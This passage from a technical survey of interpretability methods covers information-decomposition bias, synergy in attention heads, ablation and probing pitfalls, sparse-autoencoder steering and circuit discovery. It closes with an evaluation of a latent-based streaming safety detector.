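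*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, published in July 2026, is the first systematic study of this problem. With R activity levels per unit, S values of the target and N samples, the bias of synergy grows as S × R²/N, while the bias of redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. This is because synergy depends on the full table, which has S × R² cells, while redundancy depends only on the one-unit tables, which have S × R cells each. Doubling the number of bins roughly quadruples the bias of synergy and no more than doubles that of redundancy, so finer bins make any pair of units look more synergistic. The paper reports the same imbalance with BROJA, MMI and the Williams and Beer rule.

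They tested three corrections:

- Quadratic extrapolation recomputes the decomposition on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve with terms in 1/N and 1/N², and extends it to unlimited data. With one estimate at each size, the corrected value is (8 × full − 6 × half + quarter)/3. This refines the half-data check from the previous section.
- Shuffle subtraction applies the previous section's label-shuffling correction to the parts of the decomposition.
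- The merged correction combines the two bias estimates, with weights tuned on simulated data.

Extrapolation tends to leave synergy estimates slightly too high, and shuffling tends to leave them slightly too low, so computing both gives a rough range for the true value. The evidence for these biases comes from simulations, not a proof. The merged correction performed best. With 512 samples, corrected estimates stayed accurate with up to six bins per variable, while uncorrected estimates stayed accurate with only up to two.

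All three corrections worked well when N was larger than 4 × S × R × R. For the two useless units, this means more than 128 samples, so 100 are not quite enough. The joint score still needs correcting at that size, because with exactly 128 samples it would be 0.085 bits too high.

The rule also assumes that the data fill the bins fairly evenly, as in the simulations. For two sparse-autoencoder latents that are each on or off and a yes/no label, it requires only 32 samples. But two rare latents may be active together on only one token in a million, as in an earlier example, and 32 samples would almost certainly not include such a token.

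### Recordings that changed their verdict

The researchers then used BROJA to reanalyse recordings of pairs of neurons from three earlier experiments. Every recording satisfied the rule. The last column gives the excess in uncorrected synergy as a share of the corrected value.

| Recording | S | R | Samples per session | Samples required | Excess synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex, loud or quiet tone | 2 | 3 | 140 | 72 | 60% |
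| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 12 | 2 | 870 | 192 | 200% |
| Macaque auditory cortex, natural sounds | 399 | 2 | 43,092 | 6,384 | 800% |

In both recordings from auditory cortex, the uncorrected estimates showed more synergy than redundancy. Every correction removed or reversed that difference, while redundancy barely changed. Each recording did contain some synergy, because the estimate stayed above zero even after shuffle subtraction, which tends to underestimate it.

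The largest percentage comes from the recording with by far the most data. By the plug-in formula, the joint bias there is at most about 0.02 bits, which would be negligible next to a large effect, but the true synergy was much smaller than that. A large sample therefore isn't enough by itself, because the bias has to be small compared with the synergy being measured.

The problem gets worse with three sources because the joint table has S × R³ cells. The same study decomposed the information that magnetic recordings from three visual areas carried about an image, in 30 people with 519 to 864 trials each. Before the image appeared, the true information had to be zero, yet the uncorrected estimate showed considerable synergy. After the image appeared, the correction removed almost 17 times as much synergy as it left, and the remainder was not significant.

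Analysts of language models can run a similar control. A model that generates text from left to right can't use words that come later, so units scored before the relevant word appears should show no synergy about it if the earlier text gives no clue to it.

### Reasoning steps in a thousand cells

Work on language models often uses far fewer samples than the sampling rule requires. In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) use BROJA to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning. They generate up to 50 versions of a problem with different numbers, turn the current step, all earlier steps and the final answer into vectors, and sort each kind of vector into 10 clusters. They count a step as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps sufficiently exceeds both its unique information and its synergy.

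The joint table has 1,000 cells but at most 50 samples, and the rule requires more than 4,000. For a few problems they generated 1,000 versions, and for one of these they also varied the number of clusters. At one step, going from 10 to 20 clusters raised redundancy from 0.362 to 0.503 and synergy from 0.118 to 0.335. Finer clusters can reveal real information, but sampling bias would also produce this pattern, with synergy nearly tripling while redundancy rises by 39%.

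The largest component at each step stayed the same. The measure identified redundant steps in a labelled dataset with 61.9% accuracy, over 10 percentage points better than two simpler methods. It may well be useful as a detector, but its individual values are not reliable measurements of synergy.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

The most prominent claim about synergy inside language models concerns attention heads. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from brain imaging. They gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to imagining underwater humans, and had it generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the length (the L2 norm) of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

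For every pair of heads, they then measured how well the two norms at one token predict the same two norms at the next. Their method, integrated information decomposition, sorts this information into four categories at each token according to how the pair holds it, which gives 16 combinations. They kept two of these, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

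Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and heads in early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It also appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts (feed-forward blocks, only some of which are used for each token). Public checkpoints of Pythia-1B show that the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

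Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off heads in order of their synergy rank, which changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. When they added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, scores on a mathematics benchmark fell more than when they added it to random heads. Scores fell least when they added it to the most redundant heads.

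In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a small mathematics model while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half outperformed updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and updating the redundant half by about 5, with five training runs per condition. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same method to five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, using ten school mathematics questions. They also found the synergistic heads away from the outermost layers, though nearer the early layers in the smallest model. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, and slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first.

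The interventions are evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. The ranking largely follows depth, and both groups drew their random heads from across the network, so the comparison is partly between middle layers and the rest. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control.

### What the norms measure

The quantity also differs from what most readers would take "synergy" to mean. The norm measures how strongly a head writes, but not what it writes. The target is the two heads' own next norms, not a label or the model's output.

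The choice of redundancy formula also matters here. Zhang and colleagues use MMI. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define redundancy by the Williams and Beer rule in their text, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The standard argument for MMI assumes that the target is a single number, but here it is a pair of numbers.

Suppose two heads are independent. Each head's norm carries 0.2 bits about its own next value and none about the other's, so the pair carries 0.4 bits about the pair's next values. MMI assigns 0.4 bits to persistent synergy and 0 to persistent redundancy. The other fourteen parts, some of them negative, sum to zero. BROJA would classify the same information about the pair's next values as unique to each head. If the two heads are exact copies, MMI gives 0.2 bits of persistent redundancy and no synergy.

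In these two cases, then, the scale runs from identical signals to unrelated ones. A "synergistic" middle layer could be one where each head's activity persists from token to token but is only weakly related to that of the other heads. That would still be interesting, and it would explain the ablation results, because removing a head hurts more if no other head does the same job. But it would not show that the heads integrate information. One could check this explanation by ranking heads by how weakly their norms correlate with those of other heads, and seeing whether that ranking predicts the ablation results as well as the synergy ranking does.

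Choosing the model's answer as the target avoids part of this difficulty. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, treat the picture and the question as two sources of information about a model's answer. Across 26 models, synergy made up a larger share on a general visual reasoning test and a test for hallucinated objects, while the question alone accounted for more on medical images and a second hallucination test. Because experimenters can remove either input, the team could compare the decomposition with the drop in accuracy when the picture was missing.

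### Redundancy in every triple

Bouchaffra (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about heads in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. He recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 mathematics questions, then computed the interaction information of triples of heads in the same layer. Every triple in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative value, which he interprets as higher-order redundancy.

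The printed numbers may have another explanation. If a head's attention pattern never repeats in 500 examples, its plug-in entropy reaches its ceiling of ln 500 = 6.215 nats, and so does the entropy of any pair or triple that includes it. The estimated mutual information between two such heads is then 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215 nats, the value the paper reports for nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer.

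For three heads, the interaction information is the sum of the three pair entropies, minus the three single entropies, minus the entropy of the triple. If all these entropies are at the ceiling, the result is −6.215. One head in GPT-2's first layer varied less, and its lower entropy would account for the lowest pair values, about 5.4 nats. A triple containing that head should then be near −5.4, and the reported example is −5.403. Three heads that attended to tokens at random, independently of one another, would produce similar values as long as their patterns hardly ever repeated, so the negative sign is not evidence of redundancy.

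Bouchaffra also used the scores for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. This result doesn't depend on the sign of the triples. When the pair entropies are at the ceiling, a head's pruning score rises with its own entropy, so the method in effect uses a marginal ranking, apparently a useful one, to remove the heads whose attention varies least.

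Even with better estimates, the two findings would not contradict each other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also classify early layers as redundant, and their measure reports synergy and redundancy separately, whereas interaction information can be negative in a layer with plenty of synergy. The studies also score different properties of a head, since one uses the strength of its output over time and the other uses where it attends. The choice of measure could therefore explain the disagreement even if the heads work the same way, though the shortage of samples is enough to explain the negative triples here.

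These two studies describe no correction for sampling bias, and neither do Zhang and colleagues or Halder and colleagues. The bias probably affects their estimates to very different degrees. A normal-distribution estimate for two head norms and 100 independent time points overstates the joint information by only about 0.03 bits. Successive tokens are not independent, so the true figure may be higher, and it may differ between heads that change quickly and heads that change slowly. Bias is a much worse problem for counting methods that have more cells than samples, and no correction can fix an estimate that has reached its maximum possible value.

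### The case for decomposing anyway

Riedl and Rosas argue that the field needs this vocabulary despite the difficulties. AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions between heads, for teams of models that outperform their individual members, and for people who do better with an AI than alone. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare or refute such claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task.

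In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each named a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Bias-corrected tests detected synergy over time. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both, as one might expect if a team needs a common goal as well as different roles.

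They also show how to argue for synergy without estimating it, by ruling out the other parts. People working with an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The argument is that the AI has almost no information of its own to contribute on those questions, so the improvement must be synergistic. This argument is not fully secure, because an AI that gets the final answer wrong can still supply a correct intermediate step, which would be information from the AI.

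Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, or which target, timescale, and redundancy formula to use. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored only pairs of heads, so their results can't reveal synergy that requires three or more. A full decomposition needs a lot of data and computation. Riedl and Rosas present the framework as a way to state what simpler measures capture, and they don't ask researchers to give those measures up.

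That position on the vocabulary seems reasonable. The test for emergence is more fragile, because whether synergy is above zero can depend on the formula. They recommend checking results with more than one formula, and the experiment with ten agents used both MMI and the Williams and Beer rule. But both give positive synergy for the neurons that detect French and German, where BROJA gives zero, so their agreement is a weaker check than a test that includes BROJA.

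## Testing whether the model uses the selected features

All the scores so far come from recordings of an undisturbed system, so showing that the model relies on a feature still requires an intervention. When researchers ablated units in image classifiers, the units that carried the most information were often not the ones whose removal reduced performance the most.

### Class selectivity and ablation

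Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They gave each unit a class selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then held each unit at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

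In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Selectivity differs from information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class has a low selectivity index, but Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments with mutual information.

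In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small networks on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each network. They scored every neuron by its mutual information with the class, then removed neurons cumulatively in order of score. Across a whole digit network, removing the lowest-scoring neurons did more damage than removing random ones. But within a single layer, removing low-scoring neurons mostly did less damage than removing random ones, and removing high-scoring neurons mostly did more.

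The reversal happens because the layers differ. First-layer neurons detect general patterns, so each has little information about the class, but the second layer can't work without them. Second-layer neurons score higher but share much of their information, so the network can lose many of them. Amjad and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within each group, and they advise against comparing scores across layers. Depth raises the same problem for the ablations of synergistic heads in the previous section.

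This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. In their CIFAR-10 network, they found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. One likely reason is batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activity. Their convolutional networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between score and damage in networks with batch normalization. Mutual information therefore seems to predict importance within a layer only in some kinds of network.

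The CIFAR-10 results also show that redundancy can affect what happens when neurons are removed. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, and removing the other 180 had almost no effect, so the scores identified the neurons that the network used in that layer. In the fourth layer, 100 high-scoring neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network stopped working. Someone who removed only the top 100 would have underestimated how much the network relied on that group.

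If a score measures how informative features are about one class, the effect of removing them should also be measured on that class. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on AlexNet, an early image classifier, in which researchers removed the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class. The network's probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average, although such removals have only a small effect on overall accuracy.

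### Training networks without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained with. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked instead whether networks need to develop selective units at all. They added the average selectivity index to the training objective, with a setting that could reward or penalise it, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

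In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward reduced Tiny ImageNet accuracy to about 25%.

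The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers. A network that classifies well must still carry the class information, so the penalty seems to have produced a more distributed code.

The experiment shows that training can produce a good network without selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 review, draws on such work to suggest that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That conclusion is too strong for an analyst studying a particular trained model.

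### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers who rank neurons in language models often judge the ranking by training a probe on the top neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that high accuracy could be due to the probe instead of the ranking. To separate the two effects, they combined each probe with rankings from other methods.

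The experiments mainly used multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer in its word representations, and covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. Three methods ranked the neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used greedy selection with a probe that assumes normally distributed activity. The third, called Probeless, used the difference between each neuron's average activity for different labels. The experiments also included random rankings and reversed versions of all three.

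In about half of the 156 cases, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own. The probe that assumes normal distributions was often more accurate, but it was also good at memorising arbitrary labels for words, so part of its accuracy had nothing to do with grammar. The linear probe was more accurate with the other probe's greedy ranking when it used few neurons, and with its own ranking when it used many. A fair comparison of rankings therefore uses the same probe for each.

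To see which neurons the model used, Antverg and Belinkov changed neurons' values and read the words the model produced. Setting neurons to zero revealed very little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When errors appeared, the model usually produced common words or punctuation, which doesn't show whether the neurons handled gender or tense.

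They got much clearer results by shifting neurons towards another label. To turn a masculine word feminine, for example, they took the difference between a neuron's average activity for feminine and masculine words, and added a multiple of it to the neuron's current activity. For gender in Spanish, they compared the two interventions on the same 50 neurons in layer 2:

| Intervention on the top 50 neurons | Outputs that were wrong | Right word with the wrong gender |
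|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shift towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

The right-hand column is the informative one because it counts the cases where the intervention changed only the word's gender. Shifting the bottom-ranked neurons did not affect the output.

Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings at choosing neurons for a probe, but in most cases it did best at choosing neurons to shift. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between label averages and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference. The neurons it selects therefore also receive the largest changes. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total amount of change.

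### Latents that follow the input and latents that change the output

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Analysts usually name a latent after the text that activates it, then try to steer the model's writing towards a concept by amplifying that latent. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured separately what text activates a latent and how amplifying it changes the model's output.

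For each latent, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if applied directly to the output layer. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt and measured the resulting probability of the highest-ranked token from the list.

They scored 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Most latents in the first half of the layers followed the input and had almost no effect on the output, while the pattern was reversed in the last third. One latent, which responds to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

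Removing latents with output scores below 0.01 improved steering considerably. This filter discarded about 60% of the latents and raised the average number of concept-related tokens in a short continuation by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. The measure favours the filter somewhat, because it counts tokens from the same list of 20.

AxBench, a steering benchmark, gives a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's earlier results for autoencoders, but only part of it came from the filter, since their unfiltered run also beat those results. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, compared with about 1.07 for asking the model for the concept in the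 prompt. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, which may make the remaining set easier.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and rated each one by how well short descriptions of its latents predicted when they would be active. The rank correlation between this rating and steering performance was only 0.298. They then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over selection by output score, though they also kept the best-performing group of latents for each autoencoder, which may account for some of the gain. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about zero.

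Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, directly tested statistical rankings by choosing the top latents on four scores: the difference in a latent's average activity, the difference in how often it is active, a combination of the two, and its mutual information with the model's behaviour. The tasks were changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and settling conflicts between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt.

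Success rose quickly with the number of latents, then levelled off or fell. In another test, each of 32 sets combined the top 50 latents with 50 drawn at random from around ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. We would expect a few to do so by chance if latents in that range were about equally useful, so the result mainly shows that their exact order means little.

A latent can also rank low because the autoencoder has split one concept among several similar latents. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced some of the selected latents with others whose directions resembled those of the top-ranked ones. Across two models, this raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and by 0.3 to 4.2 points when the original selection used mutual information. Nobody knows the best possible set, so the statistical scores could fall short of it by more than these gains.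 They were still useful. For sentiment in Llama 2 7B, the top latents by mutual information raised success from 38.2% to 65.6%, and the improved selection reached 66.9%.

Steering also tests something different from ablation. Suppose French text never activates a latent, but forcing that latent on makes the model write French. Steering would show a strong effect, yet ablating the latent would not change how the model normally handles French. Conversely, a middle-layer latent may have a low output score and still matter, because later layers transform its information before it reaches the output.

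Removing latents gives equally uneven results. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robot arms from camera images and instructions. In OpenVLA, which succeeded at 68% of simulated tasks, they silenced the top five latents of each ranking one at a time. Silencing latents that changed at key moments, such as grasping an object, lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average. Silencing latents with the highest average activity lowered it by 4.5 points over the whole task and 4.2 around the key moments, while silencing random latents had no clear effect.

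In a second robot model, the effect of silencing a latent depended heavily on its location. In the part that processes images and language, silencing a latent lowered success by no more than about 3 points on average. In the part that produces the movements, the latents selected by each of the three rankings included some whose removal cut success from about 96% to 15% or less. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity in that part of the model, not as evidence that the latents represent particular events.

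### Three cases that look alike

Amjad and colleagues describe two cases where mutual information misrepresents a neuron's importance: identical neurons that can replace each other, and two neurons whose XOR is the class. A third case, copies that later layers ignore, shows why ablating one neuron at a time doesn't fully solve the problem.

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the network always predicts it correctly. The experimenter removes a unit by setting it to 0. In the second row of the table, the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. In the third row, its output is determined by another neuron.

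| Pair of units | Score of each | Accuracy without one | Accuracy without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to an XOR | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Two copies that later layers both read | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Two copies that later layers ignore | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

Ablating one input at a time corrects the marginal score for the XOR inputs, because removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance. But ablating one of two copied inputs gives the same result whether the network uses the copies or ignores them, and only removing both distinguishes the two cases. Leavitt and Morcos similarly warn that if several neurons share an important property, ablating any one of them may suggest that the property doesn't matter.

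Testing all pairs is rarely practical. A layer of 9,216 neurons has 42 million pairs, which would take about 16 months at one second per test, and three copies would still pass unnoticed. If removing a whole group of units destroys the behaviour, there is a cheaper way to find the copies in it:

1. Start with every unit in the group removed.
2. Restore one unit. If the behaviour comes back, remove the unit again. If not, leave it in place.
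3. Continue until every unit has had a turn.

For a group of 200 units, this takes 200 tests instead of 19,900. All interchangeable copies stay on the removed list, because restoring any one of them brings the behaviour back, while copies that later layers ignore come off the list. However, the procedure finds only one of the two XOR inputs, since restoring the first does nothing while the second is missing. Ordinary single ablation finds both, so the two methods complement each other.

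Random groups are another option, but they need enough repetitions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted text, disables four, six or all eight heads in a layer, drawing three random subsets for each size. If two particular heads were backups for each other, there would be about a 48% chance that none of the three random sets of four included both. This design is better for testing whether a layer matters than for identifying the heads responsible.

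### AND and OR in circuits

Circuit discovery is the search for the connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute many of its failures to how components combine. A later component may need all its inputs (an AND), need any one of them (an OR), or receive a separate contribution from each (what they call an adder).

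Researchers test a connection with two versions of a text. The normal version might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with "Alice". They can run the normal text and insert one activation from the corrupted run, or run the corrupted text and restore one activation from the normal run. The table gives the expected effect on the answer. Its last row adds the ignored copy from the previous example.

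| How the inputs combine | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Lost | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Recovered |
| Adder | Partly lost | Partly recovered |
| Copy that later layers ignore | No effect | No effect |

Restoration can distinguish a backup from an ignored copy without removing groups of features. Most circuit-discovery methods use only corruption, so they find all the inputs to an AND but miss some or all of the inputs to an OR. Methods that use only restoration have the opposite problem.

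Chen and colleagues combined both interventions in three existing methods and tested them on GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, using three tasks, including the one above. With the same number of connections, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the usual ones. But removing a combined circuit did more damage, which suggests that it left fewer backups in the model. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds.

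In the task with Mary and John, the inputs to an OR almost always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function, while the inputs to an AND typically came from components with different functions. One would expect this if ORs are backups and ANDs combine different kinds of information.

The classification depends on some of the analyst's choices. A connection counts as an AND if only corruption finds it, as an OR if only restoration does, and as an adder if both do. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some adders will be misclassified, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number from each. Swapping the normal and corrupted texts also changes the labels, turning every AND into an OR, because corrupting one run is the same operation as restoring the other.

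Both interventions can miss a component whose activity is the same in the two texts. In the earlier example of negated statements, A represents the claim without the "not", and B represents the "not". If the corrupted statement differs only by a "not", swapping A changes nothing, even though the model's output depends on A. The analyst should therefore use several kinds of corruption, including one that changes the claim.

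### Self-repair

A backup component can also become active only after another component is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly silences units and so might have taught it to compensate for missing ones. The researchers also found that late MLP blocks normally reduce the score of the most likely token.

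To measure such self-repair, researchers compare a head's direct contribution to the output with the total change in the output when they remove the head. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the correct word's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5, or three quarters of the head's contribution.

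*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this measurement for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. The study replaced each head's output with its output on other text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete and usually left a small but noticeable drop. A head may therefore contribute a lot even if replacing its output has an effect close to zero in a small sample.

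Self-repair can occur without a dedicated backup. In the task with Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output, and some later "negative" heads push its score back down. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers remove the three copying heads, two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair. These two heads suppress the name less because there is less copying to counteract, which looks like compensation.

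Self-repair makes the word "reliance" ambiguous. If the answer survives without a head, the model doesn't need that head, but the head may still supply most of the answer in an ordinary run. An analyst can measure both by removing the head twice, once letting later components respond and once holding them all at their original activity. The difference between the two results is the amount of self-repair.

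### States the model never visits

An ablation can also do damage just by putting the model into an unnatural state. Morcos and colleagues note that fixing a unit at a value it hardly ever takes would probably make performance collapse. Even reasonable values differ in how much damage they do. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero, but Amjad and colleagues occasionally saw the opposite in their own networks.

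Replacing a neuron's activity with its average can give it a value it never takes naturally. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may have an average of 5. Using the neuron's activity from another real text avoids this, but the combination with other neurons' activity can still be new. If two neurons are exact copies, changing only one makes their values differ, which never happens naturally. The analyst can't avoid such states entirely and has to check how much they affect the result.

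One check is to change the unit's activity gradually. Jin and colleagues scaled latents from their normal activity down to zero and found that the robot's success rate fell steeply within a narrow range. An effect that appears only under extreme changes is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the unit than an effect that appears near the unit's usual activity. Another check is to make a change of the same size in a random direction. If that does as much harm, the effect isn't specific to the selected unit.

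A crude output measure can also miss real effects. In one simulated task, Jin and colleagues amplified a randomly chosen latent by 50%. The robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average but succeeded in all 30 trials, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the change.

### An order of tests

The tests below start with those most likely to settle whether the model uses the selected features and end with searches that require a lot of computation. Every test should use data held out from the feature ranking.

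1. Choose an output measure that matches the label, such as the gender of the word for neurons that carry gender, and a second measure for unrelated abilities.
2. Remove the selected units together. Compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size and from the lowest-ranked units, all in the same layer.
3. Repeat this with a different replacement value, preferably activity from other real texts.
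4. If the damage is large and specific, remove the units one at a time to see which ones the model can't do without. Units with no effect alone may still be backups.
5. If there is little damage, restore the selected units in a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the model can use them, and other components probably back them up.
6. Shift the units towards another label and check that the output changes in the expected way.
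7. If none of this has an effect, remove larger groups that include the selected units, and use the restoration procedure to find out which members matter.

The first three steps are often enough to support a claim about a set of units. If removing ten neurons makes a model lose its ability to use French and almost nothing else, and removing random sets from the same layer does not, the model relies on that set. Claims about individual neurons also need the fourth step. The hardest claim to support is that the model does not use a unit, because testing one more group could always reveal an effect. For latents that seem to represent deception or refusal, where missing a backup could matter, an analyst should at least complete step 7 before reporting that a unit is unused.

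## Checking a claim about safety-relevant behaviour

Papers on AI safety may use "safety feature" or "safety neuron" for a unit that helps distinguish harmful text from harmless text, or for one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The first property is enough for a detector, but explaining, protecting or removing a model's refusals requires evidence of the second.

### A detector made from 32 latents

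Most safeguard models read a complete prompt or answer and then classify it as safe or unsafe. A streaming safeguard checks each token as a model writes it, so it can interrupt a harmful answer partway through. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, built one from sparse-autoencoder latents without needing labels for individual tokens:

1. Run safe and unsafe texts through an existing safeguard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, and record each latent's highest activation in each text.
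2. Score each latent by (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe), where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of those highest activations.
3. Keep the top latents, typically 32.
4. At each new token, add up their activations, weighted by their scores, and stop the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

The results use F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. The detector averaged 90.8 out of 100 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of answers. Streaming safeguards trained on labelled tokens averaged at most 84.4 on the prompts and 77.0 on the answers.

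Most of the detector's advantage on answers comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and every existing safeguard scored below 64. On BeaverTails, it scored 81.2, while the best streaming alternative scored 84.6. Fang and colleagues chose their latents using the training portions of existing safety datasets, so the detector may have learned how some benchmarks label harm.

They also ranked the latents by F1, by correlation with the label and by mutual information, estimated with a nearest-neighbour method. The rankings were highly consistent, so the choice of formula mattered little. They could still have missed something relevant, because all four formulas score one latent at a time.

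Suppose a driving assistant sees pictures of red or green traffic lights and advises "drive on" or "stop here". All four combinations of light and advice are equally common. Driving on at a red light is dangerous, and so is stopping suddenly at a green one in fast traffic. One latent is active for red lights and another for "drive on". A third signals danger and is right 75% of the time.

| Latent | Standardised difference | Correlation | F1 | Mutual information |
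|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| "Drive on" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Noisy sign of danger | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.189 bits |

As in the earlier XOR examples, the first two latents together determine whether the advice is dangerous, but on all four formulas, neither scores better than a latent that switches on at random.

The formulas are also almost guaranteed to agree. When on/off latents are all active equally often overall, and each is active more often in unsafe texts than in safe ones, all four scores increase with that difference, so they always rank the latents in the same order.

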